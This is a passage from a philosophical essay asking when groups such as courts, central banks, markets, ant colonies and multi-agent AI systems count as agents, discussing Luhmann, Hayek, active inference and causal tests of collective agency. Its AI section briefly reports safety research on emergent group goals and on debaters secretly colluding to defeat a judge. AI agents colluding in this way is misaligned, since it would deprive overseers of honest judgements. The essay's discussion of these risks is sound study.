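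Luhmann thought it could. Rottleuthner notes in *A Purified Sociology of Law* that Luhmann applied the distinction between cognitive and normative to the legal system as well as to expectations. *The Application of Niklas Luhmann's Theory of Autopoesis* explains that he regarded the system as normatively closed, because it produces its own legally relevant elements, but cognitively open, because it remains oriented to its surroundings. For example, Germany's highest court held in 1899 that tapping a power line was not theft, because only a movable thing could be stolen and electricity wasn't one. Tapping power lines did not in itself change the law, but parliament learned of the problem and made tapping a separate offence in 1900.

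Luhmann's theory is less clear about who or what has the expectations. Rottleuthner warned that Luhmann gives unusual meanings to familiar words such as "institution", and the same seems true of "expectation". If Luhmann means only that some replies fit a conversation and others don't, he has described a pattern that people can use to make predictions, which is close to Hayek's definition of order. If he means that the participants rely on this pattern, Lewis and Bicchieri can say the same without attributing expectations to anything besides the participants. The system would need some way of being wrong to have expectations of its own.

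In *The Non-linear Dynamics of Meaning-Processing in Social Systems*, Leydesdorff (2009) tried to make the idea more precise with equations for how expectations act on one another. He drew on Luhmann and on the biologist Robert Rosen's theory of anticipatory systems, which contain a model of what is coming and change in advance because of it. But anticipating in this way isn't enough to pass the test. A tree that sheds its leaves as the days get shorter anticipates the winter in Rosen's sense, but a warm winter won't change how it sheds them the next year.

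### Can the law believe that a man is dead?

The legal scholar Gunther Teubner (1989) argued in *How the Law Thinks* that law is an "epistemic subject", a knower in its own right that constructs its own reality. This is a stronger claim than that law contains expectations. He claimed the same for organisations, which in his view consist of decisions rather than people and think through their internal communications.

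In English law, for example, the Presumption of Death Act 2013 requires a court to declare a missing person dead if nobody has known him to be alive for seven years. His wife may be convinced that he ran off to Spain, and the judge may privately agree, but he is still dead in law, so his marriage ends and his heirs can inherit. If he later turns up alive, he remains dead in law until someone applies to the court and it revokes the declaration.

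The law seems to pass the test here because it treats as true something that nobody involved believes, and it has a procedure for correcting itself. But a presumption is also a rule about how to treat people when the facts are uncertain, which a court can adopt without believing anything. Teubner quotes an alternative view from the sociologist Max Weber, that ideas of collective entities exist in the minds of individuals and influence what they do. Weber could say that the judge, the wife and the bank clerk all treat the man as dead because each knows the rule and expects the others to follow it.

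Teubner replies that this loses what is new in his theory, because he thinks that law produces the "human actors" who appear in it, rather than the other way round. Langford (2025) traces the later development of Teubner's theory to this question of what a legal person is. "The deceased" and "the defendant" are legal roles, which people can fill without knowing it, but the man in Spain existed before any court declared him dead, and the declaration was wrong because of a fact about him. So it is easier to understand how the law can correct itself if it doesn't entirely create its own reality.

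In *How Institutions Think* (1986), the anthropologist Mary Douglas denied that institutions have minds of their own. She started from Lewis's account of conventions and argued that conventions last only when people come to see them as grounded in nature or reason. In her account, institutions then shape how their members classify things and what they remember. One of her examples was the Nuer, cattle herders in southern Sudan, who tend to remember the ancestors who matter for claims to cattle at a marriage and forget many of the others.

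This is an account of how institutions influence people's expectations, and Douglas gives reasons to think institutions often make errors harder to notice. If a family comes to remember two brothers from long ago as one man, no one will discover the mistake as long as the cattle go to the right people. So the Nuer's genealogies would fail the test, even though they help determine what everyone in the community expects.

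### When a central bank is wrong

An organisation can have a much more definite expectation. In November 2021, the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at about 5% in April 2022. It reached 9% that April and 11.1% in October, partly because Russia had invaded Ukraine in February. The Bank later asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His report, *Forecasting for Monetary Policy Making and Communication at the Bank of England* (2024), found that other forecasters had done about as badly, but it criticised the Bank's main economic model and outdated software, and made twelve recommendations. The Bank said it would act on all of them.

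This clearly passes the test. The forecast was the Bank's, and the committee used it in setting interest rates. The Bank recorded it, compared it with what happened, and agreed to change its methods. People did all of this, but a committee member who had privately predicted 9% would have been right while the Bank's forecast was still wrong. Someone who joined the committee in 2023 might have had to explain the Bank's error to Parliament without having made it herself. This distinction between the Bank's expectations and its members' depends on the Bank's conversability, its capacity to speak with one voice and be held to what it has said.

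Not every forecast that a central bank publishes is its own expectation. The Federal Reserve publishes its policymakers' separate projections, together with the median of each, which is the middle figure when they are put in order. The following example shows what can happen with three policymakers:

| | Interest rate at the end of this year | At the end of next year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 4.5% | +1.5 points |
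| B | 3.5% | 3.5% | 0 |
| C | 4% | 4% | 0 |
| Median | 3.5% | 4% | 0 |

The median rate rises by half a point, although the median change is zero and none of the policymakers expects that rise. The medians are inconsistent in the same way as the judges' majority votes. If the rate turns out to be 5%, all three policymakers will have been wrong, but the committee won't have been, because it never adopted the medians as its own forecast.

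Even when a committee adopts a forecast, it may not be saying what it thinks will happen. The Bank of England has long based its main inflation forecast on the path of interest rates implied by market prices, whether or not the committee expects to follow that path. If investors assume rates will rise to 5% and the committee expects to set them much lower, the forecast describes what inflation would be under a policy the committee doesn't intend to adopt. Anyone judging whether the Bank was wrong therefore has to check first what it claimed.

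## Why call a brain an agent if it has no central director either?

The Bank of England can have an expectation partly because a committee decides what the Bank forecasts. A person can also have expectations, including mistaken ones, but no committee of nerve cells decides what she expects. Her brain contains roughly 86 billion nerve cells, each responding to signals from some of the others, and none of them knows what she is thinking. If a brain can produce an agent with expectations without a director, the lack of a director can't by itself stop a market from being such an agent.

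Hayek was well placed to see the difficulty because he had theories of both the mind and spontaneous orders. In *The Sensory Order* (1952), he described the mind as a system of classification that forms among nerve cells, an idea he had first sketched as a student more than thirty years earlier.

### How nerve cells could come to expect something

In Hayek's theory, a nerve impulse counts as the smell of meat rather than a sound because of the other impulses it tends to set off, not because of any quality of its own. Impulses that set off mostly the same other impulses belong to the same class, though nothing in the brain sorts them.

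The classes come from what Hayek called linkages. When two stimuli arrive together, they leave a lasting connection between the impulses they cause, even if neither means anything to the animal yet. Over time these connections form a "map", a fairly permanent record of which kinds of events have occurred together. The map is never quite accurate, because the senses miss a great deal and an animal encounters only a small part of the world. Hayek distinguished the map from the "model", the pattern of impulses active at a given moment, which represents the animal's present situation. He compared the two to the map and counters of a war game, where the counters have meaning only through their position on the map.

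Suppose a puppy's owner opens a tin of meat every evening, and the puppy learns to link the scrape of the tin opener to the smell of meat. Months later, the dog is in the garden and hears the scrape. Impulses spread along the old connections, and the impulses that stand for meat occur before the dog can smell any. Hayek thought the model constantly runs ahead of events in this way, so an animal responds to what it expects as much as to what is already there. If the tin turns out to contain peaches, signals from the dog's nose correct the model. If it contains peaches every evening for a month, the map changes as well.

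The model also guides action. In it, going to the kitchen and staying in the garden each evoke their likely results, and hunger strengthens the impulses that represent food. Results that can't occur together cancel each other out, and painful or tiring courses of action lose strength. The dog then follows the remaining path of least resistance. Hayek insisted that this involves only a model and the thing it represents, with no separate "modeller". Lewis (2016) traces much of this account to Kenneth Craik, a British pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines.

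Hayek thought machines could have purposes in the same sense as brains. In his view, an anti-aircraft predictor, which aims a gun at where a plane will be when the shell arrives, was purposive in the way a brain is and differed only in degree. This fits badly with his later argument that a spontaneous order has no purpose because nobody made it. In 1952 he judged whether a system had a purpose by how it guides what it does, not by who made it. That seems the better criterion, and it leaves open whether a market could have a purpose.

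A brain isn't quite as leaderless as a market. In Hayek's account, signals from the higher centres specify a kind of movement, such as a fast or a quiet one, and many such signals together produce the particular movement. Wible (2025), in *Hayekian Systems, the Economy, and Complex Phenomena*, describes the mind in Hayek's theory as a complex order that a central nervous system coordinates. A brain therefore has levels of control but no director at the top. The difficulty remains even if Hayek got the details wrong, although *Hayek in Today's Cognitive Neuroscience* (2011) argues that modern research substantially supports his ideas about the cerebral cortex.

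### Do markets and science classify too?

The economist William Butos and the independent scholar Thomas McQuade have spent two decades extending this theory from brains to societies. *The Sensory Order and other Adaptive Classifying Systems* (McQuade and Butos, 2005) applied it to markets and science. *Science and The Sensory Order* (2010) says that scientific knowledge, like a person's knowledge, isn't a simple sum of what the parts contribute.

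In *Polanyi, Hayek, and Adaptive Systems Theory*, Butos and McQuade compare citations to prices. Scientists gain a reputation when others cite their work, and this feedback restrains those who stray too far from accepted views while rewarding those who stray successfully. Over many papers or trades, these interactions produce a "good enough" picture of the system's surroundings, which members can perceive and use. The physicists' dismissal of Lord Rayleigh's hydrogen experiments would then resemble a nervous system's response, because it depended on the state left by earlier results.

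Butos and McQuade also reject Polanyi's claim that science depends on scientists' devotion to truth. They think it depends instead on procedures for testing and rejecting claims, whatever the scientists' motives. This would make scientific knowledge more robust than the attitudes of any particular scientists, though scientists would still need some motive, such as rivalry, to do the testing.

Butos and McQuade use "knowledge" for any classification a system produces as it adapts to its surroundings. *Comments on Butos and McQuade* (Koppl, 2025) defends this usage and shortens it roughly to "knowledge is adaptation". In that sense a bacterium knows which chemicals to swim towards. Koppl's most interesting case is a merchant ship, an example made famous by the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins. The crew divide the work of navigation so that nobody aboard knows everything, yet the ship responds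 suitably to its position, the wind and its fuel. Koppl thinks it reasonable to call the whole ship the knower.

But a ship has a captain and a single hull, and the definition covers much looser things. It implies that the field of weeds whose mix of strains follows the weather knows about rain. Knowledge in this sense doesn't require an agent, and some supporters of the approach don't want to call such systems agents. In Cosmos + Taxis' *Symposium on William N. Butos and Thomas J. McQuade's Hayekian Systems* (2025), the economist Elisabeth Krecké agrees that governments are complex systems and concludes that modelling them as an idealised individual is a mistake. By contrast, Lenartowicz, Weinbaum and Braathen start from Luhmann's theory in *Social systems* (2016) and argue that social organisations are literally cognitive agents.

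Hayek's distinction between map and model gives a stricter test. A market has something like the map. Mill ownership, credit relationships and the money each trader has all change slowly, reflect past events and affect how the market responds to news. Today's prices and orders are more like the model. For example, the price of wheat for July delivery may rise in March because the soil is dry, months before the harvest.

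It is harder to find anything in a market that tries out alternatives. In the dog, the results of going indoors and of staying outside compete within one model before the dog moves. A market price forecasts only what will happen. When a low July price leads growers to plant less and so avoid a glut, the result looks like foresight, but each grower has to work out for himself what would happen if he planted barley instead. People could trade some contracts on the price of wheat if the government builds a canal, and others on the price if it doesn't. Those prices would represent alternatives, but the government would choose between them.

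### What else a brain has

Another difference is that the cells of a brain live or die together, and natural selection has acted on whole animals for hundreds of millions of years. Traders, by contrast, can leave a failing market. Butos and McQuade treat voluntary exit as one of the main ways markets adapt, since bankrupt firms disappear and dissatisfied people go elsewhere.

This helps explain why brains work so well, but it doesn't seem necessary for agency. An exact copy of a fox that formed by chance this morning would have no history of selection, but it would still hunt. A cooperative also remains an agent when members resign. Hayek believed that selection acts on whole societies, because groups with better rules grow and displace others. If he was right, selection acting on the whole system doesn't distinguish brains from every spontaneous order.

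The agent that wants the meat is the whole dog, not its brain, which matters to agency because it steers the body. The skull is therefore the wrong boundary for the agent, though it is clearer than any boundary a market has. Hayek treated the rest of the body as part of the brain's environment.

A dog's body can't both go to the kitchen and stay in the garden, so a conflict between the two has to end in a single course of action. A market rarely faces such a choice. If some merchants think wheat should travel by rail and others by barge, both can try. Scarcity does force some choices, since two bakers can't have the same sack of flour, but each sack is settled separately, and the trades needn't form a single course of action for the whole market. I think this is the most important difference, because the dog's single course of action is something we can explain by a goal of the whole animal.

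People often point out instead that traders have goals and nerve cells don't. As Pettit argued, this makes it harder to find evidence that a market is an agent, but it doesn't show that parts with goals can't make up an agent. In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China linked by radio, with each person doing the job of one nerve cell and the network controlling an artificial body. Block doubted that such a system would have conscious experiences. But suppose the body finds its way home when it rains. The operators may take part for money or out of patriotism, but neither motive explains why the body turned left. In the same way, the baker's assistant works for wages but bakes rye because the board has decided on it.

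A human brain also represents the person it belongs to, so she can picture herself next year and notice that she was wrong last year. Markets have a weak equivalent in contracts that pay according to how much share prices swing, since the price of such a contract is a forecast of how much other prices will move. But many philosophers count a bacterium as an agent even though it has no picture of itself, so a model of the self seems to matter more for admitting a mistake than for having a goal.

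### Ants that choose a home

An ant colony has many of the features that a market lacks, and it has no director either. The queen lays eggs but gives no orders. Most workers leave no offspring, so their genes survive mainly through the colony. Ants of the genus *Temnothorax* live in small cavities such as hollow acorns, and when a nest breaks open, the colony has to find another. A scout leads nestmates to a good site sooner than to a poor one. Once enough ants have gathered at a site, they begin carrying the rest of the colony there.

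Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, compared the choices of single ants with those of colonies. The ants chose between a nest that was darker inside and one that had a smaller entrance, both features they like. The researchers then added a decoy, a third nest that resembled one of the first two but was worse. A decoy shouldn't change a consistent chooser's preference between the original nests, because those nests haven't changed. Single ants changed their preference when the decoy was present, but colonies didn't. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes a test in which 26 colonies split about equally between two such nests and decoys had no effect.

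This is probably because ants in a colony rarely have to compare nests. Science News reported on an experiment with eight sites, four good and four poor. Ants on their own chose a good site only half the time, no better than chance. In a colony, each ant visited only one or two sites, and the colony still found a good site.

Suppose 60 scouts divide equally between nests A and B, and half of those at each nest start leading others there, so each nest has 15 recruiters. If a decoy nest is added and 20 scouts go to each of the three, A and B have 10 recruiters each. The decoy may have a few too, but A and B are still level. But a single ant that visits all three might favour B because it looks good beside the decoy.

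The number of ants at a site therefore works as a representation of how good the site is. It also guides the colony, because the ants behave differently once the number is high enough, and the whole colony then moves together. We also can't explain the colony's consistency by saying that each ant is consistent. Consistency isn't enough for agency, since Grandmont showed that orderly total demand can come from consumers who are hardly rational. But together with the flexible search for a home, it makes a good case for calling the colony an agent. If the colony is an agent, a group can be an agent without having a voice or a commitment to follow one. Pettit's argument did not rule this out for insects, but it did make the possibility hard to see.

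Colonies also make mistakes of their own. *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult* (Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues, 2013) found that colonies chose the better of two nests more reliably than single ants when the nests were nearly alike, but less reliably when one was obviously better. Recruitment amplifies small differences in quality, but it can also commit a colony to a poor nest that happened to attract ants early. Investors who buy a share because others are buying it run a similar risk.

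### Systems that act to make their predictions come true

Some researchers hope to replace comparisons like these with a general mathematical account. In the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference, an agent is a system that acts to keep its sensory states in line with its model's predictions. These predictions include what the agent needs. For example, a person's model predicts that she will be warm, so when she is cold she can either revise her beliefs about the room or act to get warm.

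The quantity she reduces is called free energy. It is the sum of two parts:

*F* = surprise + error in her beliefs

Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that her model gave to what she senses. The second part measures how far her beliefs are from those that Bayes' rule would give her, and it is never negative. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the window is open, and then she feels cold. Her model gave an 80% chance of feeling cold if the window is open and a 10% chance if it is shut, or 17% overall.

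| | Surprise | Error in beliefs | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| She still thinks there is a 10% chance the window is open | 1.77 | 0.32 | 2.09 |
| She raises the chance to 47%, as Bayes' rule requires | 1.77 | 0 | 1.77 |
| She shuts the window, feels warm and updates her beliefs | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |

Thinking removes the error in her beliefs, but only acting makes her warm.

To apply this to a group, we have to decide what is inside it. Active inference does this with a Markov blanket, a set of states that separates the inside from the outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, we can learn nothing more about the inside by observing the outside. A person's blanket might be her sense organs and muscles.

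Conor Heins and colleagues (2024), in *Collective behavior from surprise minimization*, simulated animals that act to reduce surprise, for example when their distance from their neighbours isn't what they expected. The groups stayed together, circled or travelled in one direction, although the researchers hadn't programmed those patterns as rules. Small changes in the individuals' beliefs could change the group's behaviour in ways that were hard to foresee. But the predictive models in this simulation belong to the individuals, so a school of fish may move like a single animal without the school itself predicting anything.

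In *As One and Many*, Peter Waade and colleagues (2025) asked how to find a model of a group as a whole. They started from the view that a collective of active-inference agents can form a larger agent if it maintains a Markov blanket as a group. They simulated such a collective choosing repeatedly among options with uncertain rewards, then estimated which single model best accounted for the group's behaviour. Even in this simple task, the group's model was related to its members' models in a complicated way, so averaging the members wouldn't have produced it.

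An ordinary market does not easily meet the blanket condition. Every wheat merchant can watch the weather, read the news and talk to people who never trade wheat. Since outside events reach all the traders directly, it isn't clear that any of them are inside the blanket. A defender could treat the traders as the blanket and the prices as the interior, but then the supposed thinker would be only a list of prices.

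Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues (2022) raised a more basic objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. Markov blankets began as a feature of statistical models, where they depend on which variables a researcher includes, so finding one in a model doesn't show that the system really has such a boundary. The paper also distinguishes a scientist who makes inferences with a model of a system from a system that makes inferences itself. The scientist's success is not evidence that the system makes inferences.

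The wheat market after the hail shows how easy it is to confuse the two. An economist could give it a model in which the weekly shortage is normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 10 thousand sacks. Apart from a constant, the surprise of a shortage of *s* thousand sacks is then *s*²/200. As the shortage falls from 30 to 12, 4.8 and 1.92, the surprise falls from 4.5 to 0.72, 0.12 and 0.02. The market behaves as if it were acting to confirm a prediction of no shortage. The same is true of a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl, if we give it a model that predicts it will be there.

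One way to answer the objection is to look for the part of the system that carries the prediction, change it, and see what happens. If we broke the dog's connection between the scrape and the meat, it should stop running indoors at the sound, however hungry it was. If we carried enough extra ants to the worse nest, the colony should start moving there. The Kelly market passes this test too. When A and B have equal wealth, the price is 0.6. If we move half of A's money to B, the price falls to 0.5, even though neither has changed his mind. So the distribution of wealth carries the forecast, but the Kelly market has no action of its own to base on it. In the wheat market we can't even find a separate prediction to change, because to make the market settle at a shortage of 10 thousand sacks, we would have to change what the buyers and sellers do.

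## When do several AI agents form one agent?

AI agents are AI systems, usually built on language models, that take actions over several steps towards a goal. They are much easier to experiment on than a wheat market, which nobody can rerun with different merchants to see what maintains its pattern. A researcher can copy the agents, rewrite their instructions and put them through the same situation hundreds of times.

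Safety researchers have a practical reason to ask when several AI agents form one agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists "emergent agency" among the dangers of letting many advanced AI systems interact. A group might gain a capability or a goal that none of its members has. For example, a program that plans experiments, one that predicts the properties of molecules and one that works out how to make them could together design dangerous chemicals. As an example of a new goal, Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation bots on a social network that each try only to increase engagement or filter out unpopular content, but that together shift users' political views.

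Hammond and colleagues follow Dennett in attributing a goal to a group when doing so helps to predict what the group will do. By that standard, the example of the bots is incomplete, because the shift in users' views could be a side effect. It would look more like a goal if the bots found another way to produce the shift when their first way was blocked. Hammond and colleagues admit that the subject is speculative, and in February 2025 they knew of no case of collective agency among agents built on language models.

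In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat group agents as one possible route from roughly human-level AI to AI more capable than large organisations of people. They suggest that AI agents could form group agents in List and Pettit's sense, such as fully automated corporations, either by design or by emerging from a market in AI services. They also describe economies of AI agents that use prices and auctions to solve problems no participant understands.

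An automated corporation could have something like a board that speaks for it. An economy of AI agents, by contrast, might have no goal even if it outperforms all its members. An ordinary wheat market has no goal, yet it allocates grain better than any merchant could. So we need one test for whether a group has goals and another for what it can do.

### A simple model of a complicated group

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, turn Dennett's idea into such a test. It works like this:

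1. Write a detailed model of the members, including what each one decides, what those decisions affect, and how each member would adapt if other parts of the model changed.
2. Write a simpler model in which one decision-maker, with one utility function, takes the place of the group.
3. Specify two translations. The first, *τ*, turns outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one. The second, *ω*, does the same for interventions, which are changes that somebody makes to part of the model, such as giving a member different preferences.
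4. Make an intervention *y* in the detailed model and the corresponding intervention *ω*(*y*) in the simple one, and compare the results.

The group counts as a collective agent, on this account, if the two models always agree:

*τ*(outcomes of the detailed model after *y*) = outcomes of the simple model after *ω*(*y*)

This has to hold for every intervention that *ω* covers, and when nobody intervenes. Interventions matter because a model that fits today may fail after a policy change, as Kirman found with representative consumers.

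The main example is the actor-critic, a common type of learning program. Suppose one chooses a courier's route and is rewarded whenever the customer leaves a tip. The parcel arrives early 30% of the time by the main road and 60% of the time by a lane. The actor picks the route, and the critic predicts the chance of a tip on each route. The actor's only goal is to get a high prediction from the critic, and the critic's only goal is to predict accurately, so neither is trying to get tips.

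| | Chance of a tip, main road | Chance of a tip, lane | Actor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer tips 90% of the time if the parcel is early, 20% if it is late | 41% | 62% | Lane |
| Same customer, but roadworks cut the lane's chance of being early to 10% | 41% | 27% | Main road |
| No roadworks, but a new customer tips 20% of the time if it is early, 90% if it is late | 69% | 48% | Main road |

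Once the critic has learned the new figures, the program does what a single agent would do if it wanted tips. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models match for programs of this kind.

The whole program has a reason to influence the parcel's arrival time, but someone who inspected the parts separately could miss this. In the detailed model, a standard method for finding out what an agent has a reason to influence suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has a reason to influence the arrival time.

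However, the result depends on which interventions *ω* covers, which here are changes to the roads, the customers and the choice of route, but not tampering with the critic. If somebody rewrote the critic so that it always favoured the lane, the actor would take the lane whatever customers did. The simple model can't represent that change because it has no critic.

### Agents that want nothing

If we test for agency by checking whether a system maximises some utility function, everything passes, because anything maximises a constant utility. For example, if a stone has a utility of 5 whatever happens, it maximises its utility by lying still.

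Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose rule for responding to what it observes differs in at least two situations. A thermostat doesn't obviously meet this condition. Its output changes with the temperature, but its rule is always to switch on the heating when the room is cold. If an electrician connected it to an air conditioner by mistake, it would still switch on the air conditioner when the room was cold. An agent that wanted a warm room and knew about the mistake would change its rule.

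This definition allows them to prove that some groups are not agents. Their Proposition 16 rules out a non-trivial collective agent under these conditions:

- Every member follows a fixed rule, whatever happens to the other parts of the model.
- The translation keeps all the information that the group's decision responds to.
- Every intervention in the simple model corresponds to some intervention in the detailed one.

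If the members' rules never change, the way their combined decisions depend on what they observe never changes either. Since the translation loses none of what they observe, the simple model's decision-maker must also have a fixed rule. A non-trivial agent's rule has to change at least once, so this decision-maker can't be a non-trivial agent.

The condition about information is there because a fixed rule can seem to change when we describe the situation too coarsely. Suppose each room's heater comes on below 18 degrees, but the simple model records only whether the room is below 20. If milder weather raises most of the cold rooms from 15 degrees to 19, the heaters come on in fewer of the rooms recorded as below 20, although their rule is the same.

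Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this could help with debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. The method could fail if the debaters secretly worked together. But the proposition may rarely apply to capable agents, because much of their usefulness comes from adapting to what their actions achieve. When its conditions don't hold, we can't draw a conclusion from it either way.

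Members who all want the same thing don't necessarily form one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example, which we can picture as two robots carrying a table through one of two doors. Both robots get 1 point if they use the left door, 2 points if they use the right door, and nothing if they pull in different directions. If both are heading left, neither can do better by changing direction alone, so they may well go left. A single agent controlling both robots would always go right. The robots therefore fail the test, because the simple model, which treats them as one agent, allows only the right door, while the detailed model, which treats them as two, allows either.

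The robots would pass if each chose a door assuming that the other would adapt to its choice, because both would choose the right-hand door. So whether they form one agent depends on how they reason about each other as well as what they want.

### The wheat market takes the test

Jørgensen and colleagues mention that we might describe a market of buyers and sellers as a collective agent, even though it has no leader and its members have different objectives. Pettit, however, used a market as an example of something that only looks like an agent. The earlier wheat market example can help explain the disagreement.

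Imagine a planner who chooses how much wheat people trade, and who wants to maximise its value to the buyers minus its cost to the sellers, both measured in euros. We can compare the planner's choices with what the market does, in thousands of sacks a week:

| | Market | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Before the hail | 80 | 80 |
| After the hail | 70 | 70 |
| No hail, but a fashion for cake | 100 | 100 |
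| After the hail, with a €20 price cap that everyone obeys | 50 | 70 |

If we consider only changes in the weather and in people's tastes, the market behaves exactly like the planner and passes the test. If we also consider price caps, it fails, because the planner wouldn't care what price the buyers paid.

Pettit could accept all these figures and still say that the traders' wish for gain explains them. The causal test can't settle this, because it measures only whether the simple model is accurate. Even the marble in the bowl can pass if we count the bowl's shape as something that can change, because the marble settles at the lowest point of each new bowl, as an agent that wanted to be as low as possible would. Jørgensen and colleagues don't claim to capture everything philosophers mean by agency. Passing their test shows that we can safely predict a group by treating it as one agent, at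 least under the interventions we have considered.

### Five countries and a thousand voters

Real groups will seldom match a simple model perfectly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how close some simulated groups came. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their own country should pollute. Each citizen benefits from their own country's pollution, up to a point, and suffers from the world's total.

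The researchers then made citizens less keen on pollution, by different amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. They tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with the same kind of utility function as a citizen. They trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences, then tested it on 500 more. They compared its results with a baseline prediction that pollution levels would not change.

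They tried three voting systems. Under median voting, the middle vote wins. Under random dictator, a randomly chosen citizen decides for the country. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism picks the option with the highest total value to the voters and charges them so that their best strategy is to report their values honestly.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat use VCG to choose between a park and a car park on the same land. Ann values the park at €50, while Bob values the car park at €30 and Cat values it at €40. The car park wins by €70 to €50. Without Bob, the park would have won by €50 to €40, so his bid costs the other two €10 overall, and he pays €10. Cat pays €20 by the same calculation. Ann could win by claiming that the park was worth €80 to her, but she would then have to pay €70 for something she values at €50.

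| Voting system | Prediction error | Baseline error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The VCG result is mainly a check that the method works. VCG maximises the sum of the citizens' utilities, and in this simulation that sum has the same form as the utility function the researchers gave a country. So they already knew that an exact translation existed, and the remaining error arises because the network did not learn it perfectly.

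The result for median voting is more informative, because it was not guaranteed. But the citizens voted on a single number, and each had one favourite level and liked other levels less the further they were from it. These conditions prevent the inconsistent majorities that arose among List and Pettit's judges. A country that voted on pollution, taxes and energy together might be harder to treat as one agent.

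The failure under random dictator is harder to interpret. After each draw, the country does exactly what the chosen person wants, so in a sense it always acts as a single agent. But that agent can change with each draw, and nobody can predict the draw from the citizens' preferences. The large error seems to show that the country has no stable goal, which is different from showing that its decisions lack unity.

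### Ten agents guess a number

The causal test requires a model of how each member decides, which we often lack for language models. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tried to detect from behaviour alone whether a group is more than a collection of individuals.

He used a guessing game in which each of ten agents names a whole number, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see each other's guesses and don't know how many agents are playing. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

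The game is hard for agents who think alike. Suppose the target is 47 and all ten agents guess 5. The total is 50, which is too high, so they all switch to 4. That makes 40, which is too low, so they all go back to 5. They could continue like this forever. To hit the target, some agents have to change their guess while others keep theirs, for example with seven guessing 5 and three guessing 4.

The agents in the main experiment all ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model from 2025. Riedl gave 200 groups plain instructions. In another 200, he gave each agent a persona, with details such as a name, an occupation and a personality. In the last 200, he gave the agents personas and also told them to think about what the other agents might do.

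He then looked for synergy, which is information that several sources provide together but not separately. Suppose you win a prize if two coins land on different sides. Seeing one coin tells you nothing about whether you have won, but seeing both tells you everything. One of Riedl's measures compares how well the whole group predicts its own future with how well its members do:

synergy score = *I*(*V* now; *V* next) − the sum of *I*(*Xₖ* now; *V* next) over all the agents

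Here *V* is the group's error, *Xₖ* is agent *k*'s guess (adjusted for the target), and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The score is positive if the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the sum of what each guess gives separately. The score can miss some synergy because it subtracts the same information once for each agent that provides it.

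Small samples can produce a positive score by chance. Riedl therefore compared each group's score with the scores he got after shuffling its data to break the links between agents. About 3.5% of the groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. But when he pooled the groups, the p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶.

These two findings can both be right. A p-value of 0.25 in a single group is unremarkable, but if all 600 groups had a p-value of 0.25, the pooled value would be below 10⁻¹⁶. A weak tendency in many groups can add up to strong evidence, but a small flaw in the shuffling method would also add up if it affected every group in the same way. Riedl repeated the analysis with several other methods and still found synergy, which makes such a flaw less likely. The evidence is about all the groups taken together, so we can't use it to say that the members of a particular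 group had become a unit.

The instruction to consider others made a clearer difference. Riedl measured how well the guesses of any three agents together predicted the group's next error. With plain instructions or personas alone, they predicted essentially nothing. When he also told the agents to think about the others, their guesses predicted the error significantly better than chance. The agents in these groups also settled into more distinct roles. However, three agents' guesses predicted the error no better than those of the best pair among them, so the coordination seems to have come mostly from agents aligning with each other rather than from more complicated combinations.

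This coordination didn't make the groups significantly more successful overall. Neither synergy nor overlap between the agents' information predicted success by itself, though groups with more of both did better. Riedl found similar patterns with three other fairly capable models. Groups using a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, mostly kept guessing back and forth.

We also can't infer much about goals from synergy. The two coins have plenty of synergy but no goals. A rowing crew may have hardly any, even though it has a goal, because you can tell what the other rowers are doing by watching one of them. Riedl warns that synergy doesn't imply sophisticated thought, since it also appears in very simple systems.

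Besides, his instructions gave every agent the goal of matching the target, so the experiment is about how agents combine to pursue a goal they were given. To find a goal that belonged to the group, a researcher could give the agents different goals and see whether the group kept steering towards something that none of them was pursuing.

### Markets that a designer builds to act as one

Some researchers have deliberately built a single agent out of traders. In John Holland's "bucket brigade", an early version from the 1980s, simple rules bid for the chance to act. In the 1990s Eric Baum developed the idea into the Hayek machine, which he named after the economist.

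In a system like this, small programs hold an auction at every step. The winner pays the previous winner, takes an action, collects any reward, and then receives the next winner's bid. Suppose that delivering a parcel earns a reward of 10:

| Program | Pays | Action | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 to the system | Unlocks the door | 7 from B | 2 |
| B | 7 to A | Picks up the parcel | 9 from C | 2 |
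| C | 9 to B | Delivers the parcel | Reward of 10 | 1 |

Program A makes a profit although it never touches the parcel, because it leaves things in a state that B will pay for. If a clumsy program outbids B and drops the parcel, no other program will pay to take over from it, and it loses its money. Programs that keep doing this go bankrupt and disappear.

Baum noticed that each program should ideally bid the system's expected total reward if it acts now and the best programs act afterwards. The difficulty is giving programs an incentive to bid that amount. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) uses a Vickrey auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. In a single auction of this kind, no bidder can gain by bidding more or less than the item is worth to them.

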